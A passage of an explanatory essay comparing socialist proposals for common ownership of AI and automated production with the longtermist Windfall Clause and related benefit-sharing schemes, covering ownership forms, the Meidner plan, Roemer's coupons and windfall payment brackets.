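# Socialist Common Ownership and Longtermist Benefit-Sharing of the Gains from AI

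## What is being shared, and what it means to own it

If artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the work, who should receive what it earns, and who should decide what it does? Today, both roles belong roughly to the owners of the companies that build it. Socialists and longtermists both find this unsatisfactory, though they have very different starting points.

Socialists, the older group, have argued since the nineteenth century that a community should own its productive assets in common. Automation makes this demand more urgent, because a factory without workers pays no wages. In 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock to a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Other socialists debated the plan in the American magazine Jacobin. Dustin Guastella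 defended it in *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the public built AI and should own it. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) treats the technology itself as a weapon for cheapening labour, which a change of owner would not alter.

The other group formed around longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It overlaps heavily with AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Its best-known proposal about money is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research. One of their recognisably longtermist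 arguments is that if a few people entrench extreme wealth and power, the whole future may be worse, and it hardly matters when they do it. But most of their case concerns people living through the transition, who may lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and someone can accept that part without accepting longtermism.

AI companies belong to neither group, though people and money move between them and the longtermists. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, helped to fund the Windfall Clause report, and O'Keefe's contact address on it is at OpenAI, but that does not make the clause OpenAI's policy. Similarly, OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and the proposal by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for national funds with stakes in AI are company proposals, not longtermist ones. Elon Musk's "universal high income", which the US government would pay by cheque, is Musk's own proposal. Sanders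 cites all three in support of a public fund, but the quoted sentences concern stakes and cheques, not votes or board seats.

All these proposals are forms of benefit-sharing, which covers any scheme that spreads the income or wealth from AI beyond the owners of AI firms, whether or not it changes who controls the firms.

### What counts as a gain

"Gains" can mean several things, and a scheme that shares one of them may leave the others where they were.

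Profits are the most obvious thing to share. O'Keefe and colleagues measure them before tax, and call it a windfall when one firm's annual profits reach roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product that year.

A firm's market value is the total price of its shares, and it depends on the profits investors expect in the future. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that the shares ended their first day at about $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion. Investors who had bought at the offering price were up by about 17% before the company had paid them anything. Sanders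 wants the tax paid in stock because a scheme that collects shares would capture such gains, which a scheme that collects part of annual profits would miss. But shares can also collapse. Guastella thinks the AI boom may be a bubble, and if it burst, a public fund that owned half the industry would take half the loss.

The gains from AI can also be shared through cheaper goods. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between spreading AI's use, its development, its profits and its governance. It points out that the benefits of use can spread widely even where access does not. For example, a single authorised laboratory could run a dangerous drug-discovery system and everyone could have the medicines. Falling prices can also spread benefits without any policy. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, imagines a desert where a few people own all the oases. If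 each of them keeps digging new ones, water becomes so plentiful that its price collapses, and the gain passes to everyone who drinks. But people still need some income to buy even cheap things, and not everything gets cheap. Land could become more expensive if solar panels and robot factories compete for it.

Free time is unlike the other gains. It doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and the same machine can produce it as a shorter week on full pay or as unemployment, depending on whether the worker's income continues when the work stops.

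### Why wages may stop spreading income

Economists split total income into the labour share, which people receive for work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets. According to Trammell, the capital share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 people with a total output of 100, everybody works for the same wage, and ten people also own all the machines in equal parts. The labour share is 60, so each person earns 0.6 in wages. The other 40 goes to the ten owners, who get 4 each on top of their wages, for a total of 4.6. That is unequal, but more than half of the output still goes to people for their work.

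If automation then cuts the labour share to 20 while output stays at 100, wages fall to 0.2 each and each owner's total rises to 8.2. An owner now receives 41 times as much as a neighbour who owns nothing, up from nearly eight times. Growth would restore wages to 0.6 only once output had tripled, and each owner would then receive 24.6.

Wages spread income because, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) put it in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, everyone has exactly one brain. But people can accumulate capital indefinitely and leave it to their heirs. The difference shows up in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans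 have no wealth or owe more than they own.

A fall in the labour share does not follow merely from AI being very productive. Growiec and colleagues write output as

*Y = F(K, G(H, AI))*

where *K* is physical capital, including computers and robots, *H* is human thinking, and *G* combines human thinking with AI into a single cognitive input. Production needs both machines and thinking, so everything turns on *G*. Suppose some essential tasks still require a person. AI then becomes abundant while people stay scarce, and the labour share settles at some positive level. Trammell thinks it could even rise in such a world, because demand for the remaining human work would be so strong. If AI can do every essential task alone, the labour share heads towards zero, and the invented drop from 60 to 20 is a point on the way there.

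In the same model, Growiec and colleagues treat AI software separately from physical capital. The software's share of income also shrinks towards zero in the long run, perhaps after an early surge. Firms can copy software onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes scarce and the lasting income goes to the owners of chips, data centres and robots. Taxing AI developers alone, or taking a public stake only in them, might therefore miss most of that income.

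A government could repair the invented economy in more than one way. It could tax the owners' 80 at 50% and divide the proceeds equally, which would give everyone 0.4 on top of a wage of 0.2. People without machines would return to their original income of 0.6, and owners to theirs of 4.6. Or it could transfer half the machines to a fund that belongs to all hundred people and pays them equal dividends, which would produce the same incomes. The tax funds a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. If each person holds the claim on the machines directly, economists call it universal basic capital, an income-earning asset for everyone.

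Growiec and colleagues find the same equivalence once AI can do all essential work. A 100% tax on capital income, shared equally, then yields the same incomes as dividing the capital itself equally. But the tax leaves the capital with its few owners. Growiec and colleagues speculate that these owners would have more reason to hide it, move it abroad, or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy.

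### The parts of ownership

If two arrangements can pay everyone the same and still differ, they must differ in what owners have besides income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes private ownership as a bundle of rights that varies from case to case. The four that matter most for AI are the rights to receive the income from a thing, decide how to use it, exclude other people from it, and sell it. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who owns a steel factory may close it regardless of the effect on her employees and the town. If the employees occupy the building to keep it running, the police will remove them for her.

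Furendal (2024) notes in *Collective ownership of AI* that nobody can own machine learning as such, since it is a body of mathematical ideas. A firm owns a particular model. The firm collects the fees, decides what to train the model for and when to release it, can refuse access to customers, and can sell the model to another firm.

Some theorists object to the bundle picture because they think owning something ordinarily means having the full set of rights, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as using the thing, excluding others from it, and selling it. This is plausible for land and household goods. But companies routinely sell these rights separately, most commonly through non-voting shares, which pay their holders like other shares but give them no vote.

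Anthropic has taken this unusually far. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
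| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

A member of the public who buys class A stock gets a full claim on income and a vote that will almost never change an outcome. The trustees choose most of the directors but have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The class F share lets them give away that equity, and most of the income with it, while keeping their say over the majority vote. Like Amazon and Google, the company's Public Benefit Fund has a claim on income but no votes. By Lichtenberg's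 account, it holds about 5% of Anthropic, all in class N stock.

Amazon has the right to sell its class N shares, which generally convert to class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets a vote that Amazon may not cast itself. No shareholder has the right to exclude others from using the models. The company owns them, and its managers decide who may use them.

Owners can also lose control without any special share classes. Furendal observes that where thousands of people hold a firm's stock, the executives arguably run it, and that where a state is not democratic, a small political elite can run whatever the state "collectively" owns. It therefore helps to distinguish three related terms. Common ownership means that a whole community owns productive assets, through the state, a public fund, cooperatives or some other collective body. Nationalisation is the transfer of a firm,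 or part of it, to a state. Socialisation transfers both ownership and effective control to the people who work in an enterprise or depend on it, and may or may not happen through a state. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) complains that the left has argued at length about who should hold the stock of AI firms and largely ignored who would get to decide.

The Windfall Clause concerns only income. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that they largely avoid the question of who should control advanced AI, and they say that if a firm pays its windfall in shares, those shares should carry no votes. Sanders wants the public to have both income and control, through dividends and voting shares with equal representation on each company's board.

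### Five points of comparison

One can compare any two of these proposals on five points: ground, rule of division, recipients, control and transition.

The public's claim to the gains from AI can rest on different grounds. Sanders holds that AI companies built their products out of humanity's books, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public is reclaiming something. O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on the harm that mass joblessness and extreme inequality would do. The choice of ground affects how much the public can claim. Furendal is sympathetic to the argument about data, but concludes that taken alone it shows only that AI companies owe fair compensation, which a tax might provide without any change of ownership.

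The rule of division sets the size of each share. The rule might give everyone an equal sum, give more to people in greater need, or fund whatever does the most good per dollar. Who receives the money is a separate question. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, while the Windfall Clause would spread its money across the world. The economist Cecilia Rikap, writing from the left, has objected to the Sanders plan's focus on Americans because people everywhere supplied the data.

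Control covers the decisions that remain after the money is distributed: what to build, when to release it, and whom to refuse. Transition covers who makes the change, how, and when. Sanders wants Congress to take the stock soon, by law, whether or not the companies agree. The Windfall Clause binds only firms that sign voluntarily, and they owe large sums only if they earn windfall profits.

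## What socialists mean by common ownership of automated production

Most modern arguments for common ownership of automated production go back to a few pages that Karl Marx wrote in 1858. Marx never published these pages, which come from his notebooks for *Capital*, his main work. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Grundrisse* has the first half of the passage, and MR Online (2019) has the rest.

### Marx on machines

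Marx splits the working day in two. During what he calls necessary labour, workers produce as much value as their employer pays them. For the rest of the day they do surplus labour, and the employer keeps what it yields. In a ten-hour day, each part might last five hours. If machines then double what an hour of work produces, and wages still buy the same goods, two and a half hours cover the wage. The employer could shorten the day to seven and a half hours and still get five hours of surplus labour. But the employer could also keep the ten-hour day and get seven and a half hours of surplus labour, and Marx thinks this is why employers buy machines.

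In Marx's account, a hand tool depends on the skill of the person using it, but in an automatic factory the skill is in the machinery, and the worker stands to one side as a "watchman and regulator". That skill is the accumulated science and know-how of a whole society, which Marx says capital gets free of charge. He calls this shared knowledge the "general intellect", a phrase that appears in English in the original. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the phrase with the British campaign for mass education in the 1820s.

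As machinery improves, output depends more on the state of science and less on how many hours people work. Yet in Marx's theory hours of work remain the only source of profit, so the system as a whole depends on the labour that each firm tries to minimise. Marx therefore calls capital "the moving contradiction" and expects crises in which firms produce more than they can sell at a profit, then halt production and leave people without a living.

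Marx's solution is for workers to appropriate their own surplus labour. Society would then measure its wealth in disposable time, the hours left after necessary work. He quotes an anonymous 1821 pamphlet, according to which a nation is truly rich when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve. He does not say what kind of body would own the machines.

The predicted breakdown depends on the labour theory of value, which holds that only human work creates new value. Most economists now reject that theory. Without it, the owner of a workerless factory can keep making a profit as long as the product is scarce and somebody has the money to buy it. The point about time doesn't depend on the theory, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. *Inventing the Future* (Srnicek and Williams, 2015) reports that the working week fell from sixty hours in 1900 to just under thirty-five during the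 Great Depression, so workers have gained much more free time without owning any machines. But soon after the Second World War the week settled at forty hours in much of the West, and decades of further automation did little to shorten it.

Marx also distinguishes the machine from its role as capital. A machine would still be useful if it stopped earning a profit for its owner, just as gold would still be gold if people stopped using it as money. So socialists who follow him generally want to take over machinery rather than destroy it, though socialist opponents of nationalising AI doubt that this reasoning applies to AI.

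### Three modern programmes

Srnicek and Williams demand full automation, a shorter working week with no cut in pay, a basic income, and a weaker work ethic. They intend these demands to reinforce one another. Cheap labour slows automation, because a firm has little reason to buy a robot when a worker costs less. The basic income would have to be enough to live on, go to everyone unconditionally, and come on top of the welfare state. People could then turn down unpleasant jobs, so employers would have to pay more to fill them, which would make automating them worthwhile.

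*Inventing the Future*, a book about automation from the Marxist left, says surprisingly little about who would own the robots. It lists ways of collectivising automated industry among the topics that still need research. It would fund its proposed basic income through higher taxes on the rich, carbon taxes, cuts to military spending and similar measures. So the existing owners would keep and run the machines, and the state would take a larger share of the proceeds. Srnicek and Williams accept that their proposals "will not break us out of capitalism", and present them as a platform from which to demand more.

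Much of the programme's political force comes from workers being able to refuse work, which only worries employers who need workers. If machines could do everything, people living on a basic income could still vote but could no longer threaten to strike. Srnicek and Williams expect automation to remain incomplete, so workers would keep some of this power, but it would weaken as the economy approached full automation, which is the programme's first demand.

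In a later interview, *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (Srnicek and Butler, 2018), Srnicek concedes that he and Williams never discussed ownership while writing the book, and he calls the issue "absolutely crucial". He suggests starting with data. If the public owned its health records, it could pay Google to train a tumour-detecting algorithm on them, much as a brand pays a factory to make its products, and the public would own the algorithm outright. The public owner could be a city, a cooperative, a region or an international body. Srnicek finds it easy to imagine a city running its own version of Uber and much harder to imagine public ownership of a global AI company. He also wants legal and technical barriers between public platforms and state surveillance. His precedent is the post office, which governments have often owned without having the right to open people's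 letters.

Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) has a more ambitious goal. According to the review *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, Bastani expects technology to end scarcity and abundance to lead to communism. His first steps are more familiar, starting with universal basic services provided by the state. The Isocracy Network's *Universal Basic Services and a Federal Job Guarantee (UBS-FJG)* lists these as housing, transport, education, healthcare and information, all free at the point of use. The Pensive Quill's *Getting Lost on Road to Communist Utopia* (2020) quotes Bastani as saying that they would bring much of the national economy into public ownership. Outside these services, workers would own their firms, with loans from state-owned local and regional banks. Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), a hostile review, quotes his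 rules limiting the size of these banks' loans and the area in which they lend.

Such a bank could finance a cooperative that uses AI, but could hardly finance the data centres that train it. Bastani's critics complain more broadly that the book does not explain how the reforms turn into communism. The Pensive Quill cannot follow the argument at this step, and the review of the book's thesis about abundance faults it for lacking a theory of power and class struggle. The complaint seems fair, because abundance does not settle who owns what produces it. Trammell's oasis example would have illustrated this if the owners had agreed to stop digging.

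James Muldoon's *Platform Socialism* (2022) centres on ownership. Mahnič's *Book Review* (2022) summarises its aim as social ownership of digital assets and democratic control of digital infrastructure. In *Democratise Big Tech* (2022), a Tribune interview, Muldoon warns against thinking only of nationalisation or workers' control. The nationalised industries of the twentieth century often gave their workers little say, but a platform that belonged only to its workers would leave out everyone else who uses it. If drivers ran a ride-hailing service, for example, passengers would have no vote on fares. Muldoon would have small cooperatives own some services, city governments own others, and national or international organisations own the largest. In *Platform socialism*, an interview with Grohmann, he also discusses guild socialism, an early twentieth-century British movement that wanted workers'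 guilds to run each industry.

Muldoon wrote about platforms such as Uber and Facebook before ChatGPT existed. A leading AI model has users in most countries, so his principle would seem to assign it to an international organisation that does not yet exist.

### Five forms of common ownership

These programmes combine forms of ownership that work quite differently, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose a company owns a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, and the data centres that train and run it. It has 5,000 employees and makes $50 billion a year, and its country has 100 million people.

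| Form | Who owns the model and data centres | Who receives the income | Who decides how to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| State enterprise | The state | The treasury | The government, or managers it appoints |
| Shareholding by a public fund | The company, with the fund as one of its shareholders or the only one | Shareholders, including the fund | A board, which the fund helps to elect if its shares carry votes |
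| Worker cooperative | The employees, through their membership | The employees | The employees, with one vote each |
| Commons open to all users | A community of users, none of whom may shut the others out | Nobody, as an owner; users benefit directly | The users, under shared rules |
| Economy-wide planning | Society as a whole, along with its other main productive assets | Nobody separately; the plan divides output, by need or by some other rule | A planning authority |

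As a state enterprise, the company would bring the treasury $500 a year for each inhabitant. The government could give up some of that money to sell the service at cost, or refuse to supply a customer it considered dangerous. Its complete control would pass to the next government. A ministry that ran a frontier model would also have a powerful surveillance tool, which makes Srnicek's point about the post office more pressing than it was in 2018.

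A public fund with half the shares would receive $25 billion, or $250 per person, if the company paid out all its profits. The company would otherwise operate as before, competing for customers, and would answer to its private shareholders as well as the fund. Sanders's plan takes this form.

In a worker cooperative, dividing $50 billion among 5,000 members would pay each of them $10 million a year, and if the model let them manage with 500 people, each would get $100 million. Cooperatives spread income well when a firm employs many people, but automation shrinks the workforce, so they share the gains from automation worst where it has gone furthest. Members would also have a reason not to admit anyone new.

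A commons would work differently for the company's model than for its chips. The company could publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and millions of people could use copies without getting in one another's way. But computing capacity used for one person's question isn't available for another's, so a data centre open to all would need rules for rationing and someone to enforce them. Growiec and colleagues expect the lasting income from AI to go to the owners of hardware, so a commons in the model alone could leave most of the money with them. Publication is also hard to undo, because users could agree to stop using a model that turned out to be dangerous but could not recall the copies.

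Under economy-wide planning, the company would no longer sell anything. A planning authority would assign its computing time to hospitals, schools or weather forecasting, just as it would assign steel and electricity. Planning only this company would not be enough, because if everyone else still bought and sold, it would merely be a state enterprise that assigned its computing time by plan.

The authority would have to judge whether an hour on the chips would do more good in drug discovery or in translation. In a market, hospitals and publishers bid against each other, and the price is a rough guide. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners who abolished markets in machines and materials would have no prices to compare such uses, which economists call the socialist calculation problem. Srnicek and Williams ask what could solve this problem in place of the market,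 but leave the question open.

### The Meidner plan

Sweden came closest to using public shareholding to transfer control of private industry. Its trade unions had long bargained for equal pay for equal work across the economy. This put pressure on weak firms but let the most profitable ones pay less than they could afford, and their shareholders kept the difference. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues proposed collecting that difference in shares. Meidner was an economist at LO, the confederation of Sweden's blue-collar unions, which adopted the plan in 1976.

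Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their pre-tax profits to wage-earner funds run by the unions. The companies would pay out no cash, so the money would remain available for investment. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own a shrinking part of the company.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its annual profit is 10% of its value. One-fifth of the profit is 2% of the value, so it issues two new shares, and the fund owns 2 of 102. If profits continue at this rate and nothing else changes, the number of shares grows by 2% a year, and after *n* years the original shareholders own

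*1 / 1.02ⁿ*

of the company. That falls to one-half after 35 years. If profits are 20% of the company's value, it takes about 18, so the most successful companies would change hands first.

The funds would have used their dividends to buy more shares and to pay for things like training, and union bodies would have cast the funds' shareholder votes. Individual workers would not have received shares or cheques. The plan therefore aimed at socialisation, though people who worked outside the larger companies or did not work would have gained much less.

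The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost the 1976 election after more than four decades in office. The funds were one of several issues in the campaign. The party then spent years diluting the plan, and in October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. Parliament passed a version that December. It no longer required companies to issue shares. Instead, five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a profits tax and a payroll levy, and legal limits kept the funds from taking over companies. A centre-right government closed the funds after winning the 1991 election.

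In his interview with Butler, Srnicek argues that business fought such plans because it recognised a threat to its control. His explanation fits the original plan, under which owners could work out roughly when they would lose their majority. It fits the later history less well, because by the march of 1983 the Social Democrats had already given up most of the control in the original plan. Swedish business may have feared that a weak fund would grow into a strong one, or it may have disliked the tax.

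### Roemer's coupon socialism

John Roemer, an American economist and political scientist, wanted to spread the ownership of companies equally and keep it equal. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994) he proposed that the state give every adult the same number of coupons, a second currency usable only for buying shares. People would put their coupons in mutual funds, which would use them to buy company shares and pass on the dividends, paid in ordinary money. People could switch funds at the current coupon price, but could not sell their holdings for cash or leave them to anyone. When they died, their holdings would return to the state, which would issue coupons to the next generation.

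Roemer's ban on cash sales is the main rule that keeps the rich from buying up poorer citizens' shares. Russia had no such ban when it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and much of Russian industry ended up with a few buyers.

Companies would still compete and try to maximise profit. They would raise new money mainly from banks, which would also monitor the managers. If the imaginary AI company were coupon-owned and paid out everything it earned, citizens would get an average of $500 each, as much as a state enterprise would bring in per citizen. But the government would not run the company, and its customers might notice no change.

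Roemer thought equal shareholding would also change what people vote for. Suppose a factory in a town of 1,000 people can earn an extra $1,000 by polluting, and the pollution does $2 of harm to each resident. Someone who owns a tenth of the factory gains $100 and loses $2, so they have good reason to lobby against a ban. If all the residents own equal shares, each gains $1 and loses $2, so they will want the ban. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that is tempted to release a dangerous product. But it works only if the people who bear the harm also hold the shares, because citizens of one country might be willing to collect dividends from damage done in another.

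The rule against bequests creates its own problem. An eighty-year-old who can neither sell a holding nor leave it to their children would gain most if the company stopped investing and paid out everything now. Funds serving older people might press managers to do that, and a coupon economy would need the banks or a regulator to stop them.

### Whether shared profits are enough

Roemer regarded his scheme as socialism. He thought that socialists ultimately want equality and that public ownership is only one means to it. If everyone has an equal claim on profits, companies can keep pursuing them, and society still uses markets to decide what to produce and which firms to close. He was writing just after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when it was hard to argue that planners made these decisions better.

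Other socialists think that equal ownership leaves the main problem, how production works, untouched. Marx credits the French utopian Charles Fourier with seeing that the ultimate aim was to change production itself, not just how people divide the product. A company with a hundred million equal owners still has to match its competitors. If a new AI model halves the work in an office, the firm using it will probably dismiss half of the staff, who will keep their dividends but lose their jobs. Nobody will have decided that this was better than giving everyone a shorter week. Marx measured wealth by disposable time, and by that measure an equal dividend is not enough if competition still sets the hours.

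Meidner's plan falls between the two positions. The unions would have voted on how companies behaved, which goes well beyond receiving income. But the funds would have acquired new shares only when companies made profits, so the unions would have had a stake in the profits of the firms they were pressing for higher wages. Srnicek still counts the plan among those that might have led beyond capitalism, because ownership would have given workers the power to take further steps.

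Those who want to end production for profit still have to answer Mises's objection, and they must also choose between cheaper AI and a dividend. The imaginary AI company can pay everyone $500 only because it charges its customers $50 billion more than its costs. If it served the public at cost, people would get cheaper AI but no dividend. Roemer's proposal would give citizens the dividend, while Bastani, who according to Quillette considers a basic income but prefers free services, favours the cheaper AI.

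## The Windfall Clause

A company can adopt the Windfall Clause voluntarily by signing a contract, whereas Meidner's plan could not begin without an act of parliament. The company's owners keep their shares and votes.

The idea began with Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more capable than people, he proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop such machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a company could act on this principle long before anyone knew who would succeed. Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to humanity, in equal parts or by some other universal rule. A trillion dollars was then a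 little over 1% of gross world product. No firm had ever earned close to that much, so the promise would cost very little to make.

In 2017 a version of the principle became the last of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook endorsed. It did not oblige anyone to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues set out to write a promise that would. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute, and published their report in January 2020. Their funders were OpenAI, the Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe links the report to Bostrom's principle.

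### How the contract works

The signatory is the firm that promises to pay. It makes this promise to a distributor, a separate body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. If the signatory doesn't pay, the distributor can sue.

A contract normally requires each side to give something. The distributor could do this by taking on duties, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the firm's part in them. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the promise even if it were a pure gift, because those courts have long favoured promises to charities, especially once the charity has acted on them.

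A legal challenge is more likely to come from shareholders, since directors have a duty to act in the company's interest. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give away reasonable amounts, and judges use the limit on tax-deductible gifts as a rough guide, which is 10% of taxable income. A firm with a very large windfall would owe more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. Those options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that did not make them excessive in 2005. Shareholders would also generally have only three years after the signing to sue.

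O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the clause's expected cost by imagining a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year forever. They discount future payments by 10% a year, because companies value distant money less, and arrive at a total of about $649 million in 2010 dollars. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year.

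The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the firm had a 10% chance of a windfall and payments began after ten years, the same calculation would give about $170 billion, which directors would struggle to describe as a modest donation. The legal argument therefore works best for the firms least likely to pay.

A company might sign the Windfall Clause because doing so could improve its reputation with customers and with AI researchers, who are scarce and often care what their employer does. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also expect governments to be slower to expropriate a company that has promised to share its profits, which a socialist who wants public ownership may see as a drawback.

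*The Windfall Clause* gives a historical example of a company that offered to share its large profits because it feared criticism and nationalisation. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

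### What a firm would owe

The payments work like income tax, with a separate rate for each slice of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as a proof of concept and expect others to improve on them. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $110 trillion, the figure implied by *The Intelligence Dividend*, a later proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | The same slice in dollars | Share of the slice that the firm owes |
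|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get firms used to paying, and to give courts evidence that the firms intended to be bound, before large sums are at stake.

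Take a firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

*(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209*

The bill is 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues also work through the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they put gross world product at $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion.

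That sum would be immense for a charity, but divided equally among the roughly ten billion people the United Nations expects to be alive in 2060, it would give each person only about $49 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year under these brackets, a single firm would have to earn about $37 trillion, or nearly 14% of gross world product.

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that no firm yet owed anything, although they also placed Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, in the second bracket, where small payments begin. Every technology company was then below that bracket, but NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has since passed the $110 billion threshold in half a year. It reported operating income, which is close to the pre-tax profit that the clause uses, of $63.7 billion and then $77.5 billion for its two most recent quarters.

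If NVIDIA had four quarters like its latest, it would make $310 billion, or 0.28% of gross world product. Had it signed the Windfall Clause, it would owe 1% of the $200 billion above the clause's threshold, which is $2 billion, or about 24 cents for each person now alive. A higher estimate of world output, such as $125 trillion, would reduce the bill only to about $1.9 billion. Apple exceeded the threshold by less in its 2025 financial year, when it made about $133 billion before tax.

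Neither company is close to the $1.1 trillion threshold for a windfall. But NVIDIA's operating income rose by 115% in the past year, and two more years of growth at that rate would take it past that threshold.

Because the brackets apply to each firm separately, the total owed also depends on how many firms share the profits. One signatory that earned 9% of gross world product would owe about 1.6% of gross world product. Ten signatories that earned 0.9% each would make the same total profit but together owe 0.08%, a twentieth as much. Workers could lose just as much income in either case. The clause responds to one company becoming extraordinarily rich, and does much less about a general shift of income from labour to capital.

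The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. *The Intelligence Dividend* tries to fix this by having firms pay earlier, once their annual profits reach 0.25% of gross world product, or about $275 billion. The rate would rise to 25% on profits above 1% of gross world product. A small charge collected through data centres' electricity meters would start the fund before any firm reached the first threshold. The proposal describes $275 billion as roughly triple what the most profitable companies in history have made, but NVIDIA's latest quarterly profit, annualised, already exceeds that amount.

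### Paying in shares

A promise to give away profits could put off investors, who might prefer to back a rival without one. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, partly because it would put the more public-spirited firms at a competitive disadvantage. They tentatively suggest letting signatories pay in shares.

Suppose a firm has 900 shares and, on reaching a windfall, creates 100 more for the distributor. The distributor then receives a tenth of all later dividends. If the firm needs new money, it can sell preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders. The distributor and the existing shareholders then bear the cost of the promise, and the new investors do not. Meidner's plan diluted owners in the same way, but its shares carried votes, which these would not.

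The firm could also give the distributor a contingent convertible bond at signing. The holder of such a bond can exchange it for shares only if a specified event happens, in this case a windfall.

Another variant would base payments on a firm's market value. Managers can make profits look small, for instance by spending heavily on equipment they don't need, but they cannot easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. However, a firm might owe a large sum in a year when it made no profit.

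### Closing the escape routes

A company facing a bill of hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to avoid paying it, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways it might try.

A company that signed the clause might book its profits in a subsidiary that had not. To prevent this, the contract would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. Multinationals have often delayed American tax by keeping earnings abroad, but a private contract need not allow this.

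A company that had signed the clause might pay out everything to shareholders before its payment to the distributor came due. American company law generally allows dividends only out of what is left after a company's debts, and a binding promise to the distributor would be one of those debts. This safeguard fails if the promise turns out not to be binding.

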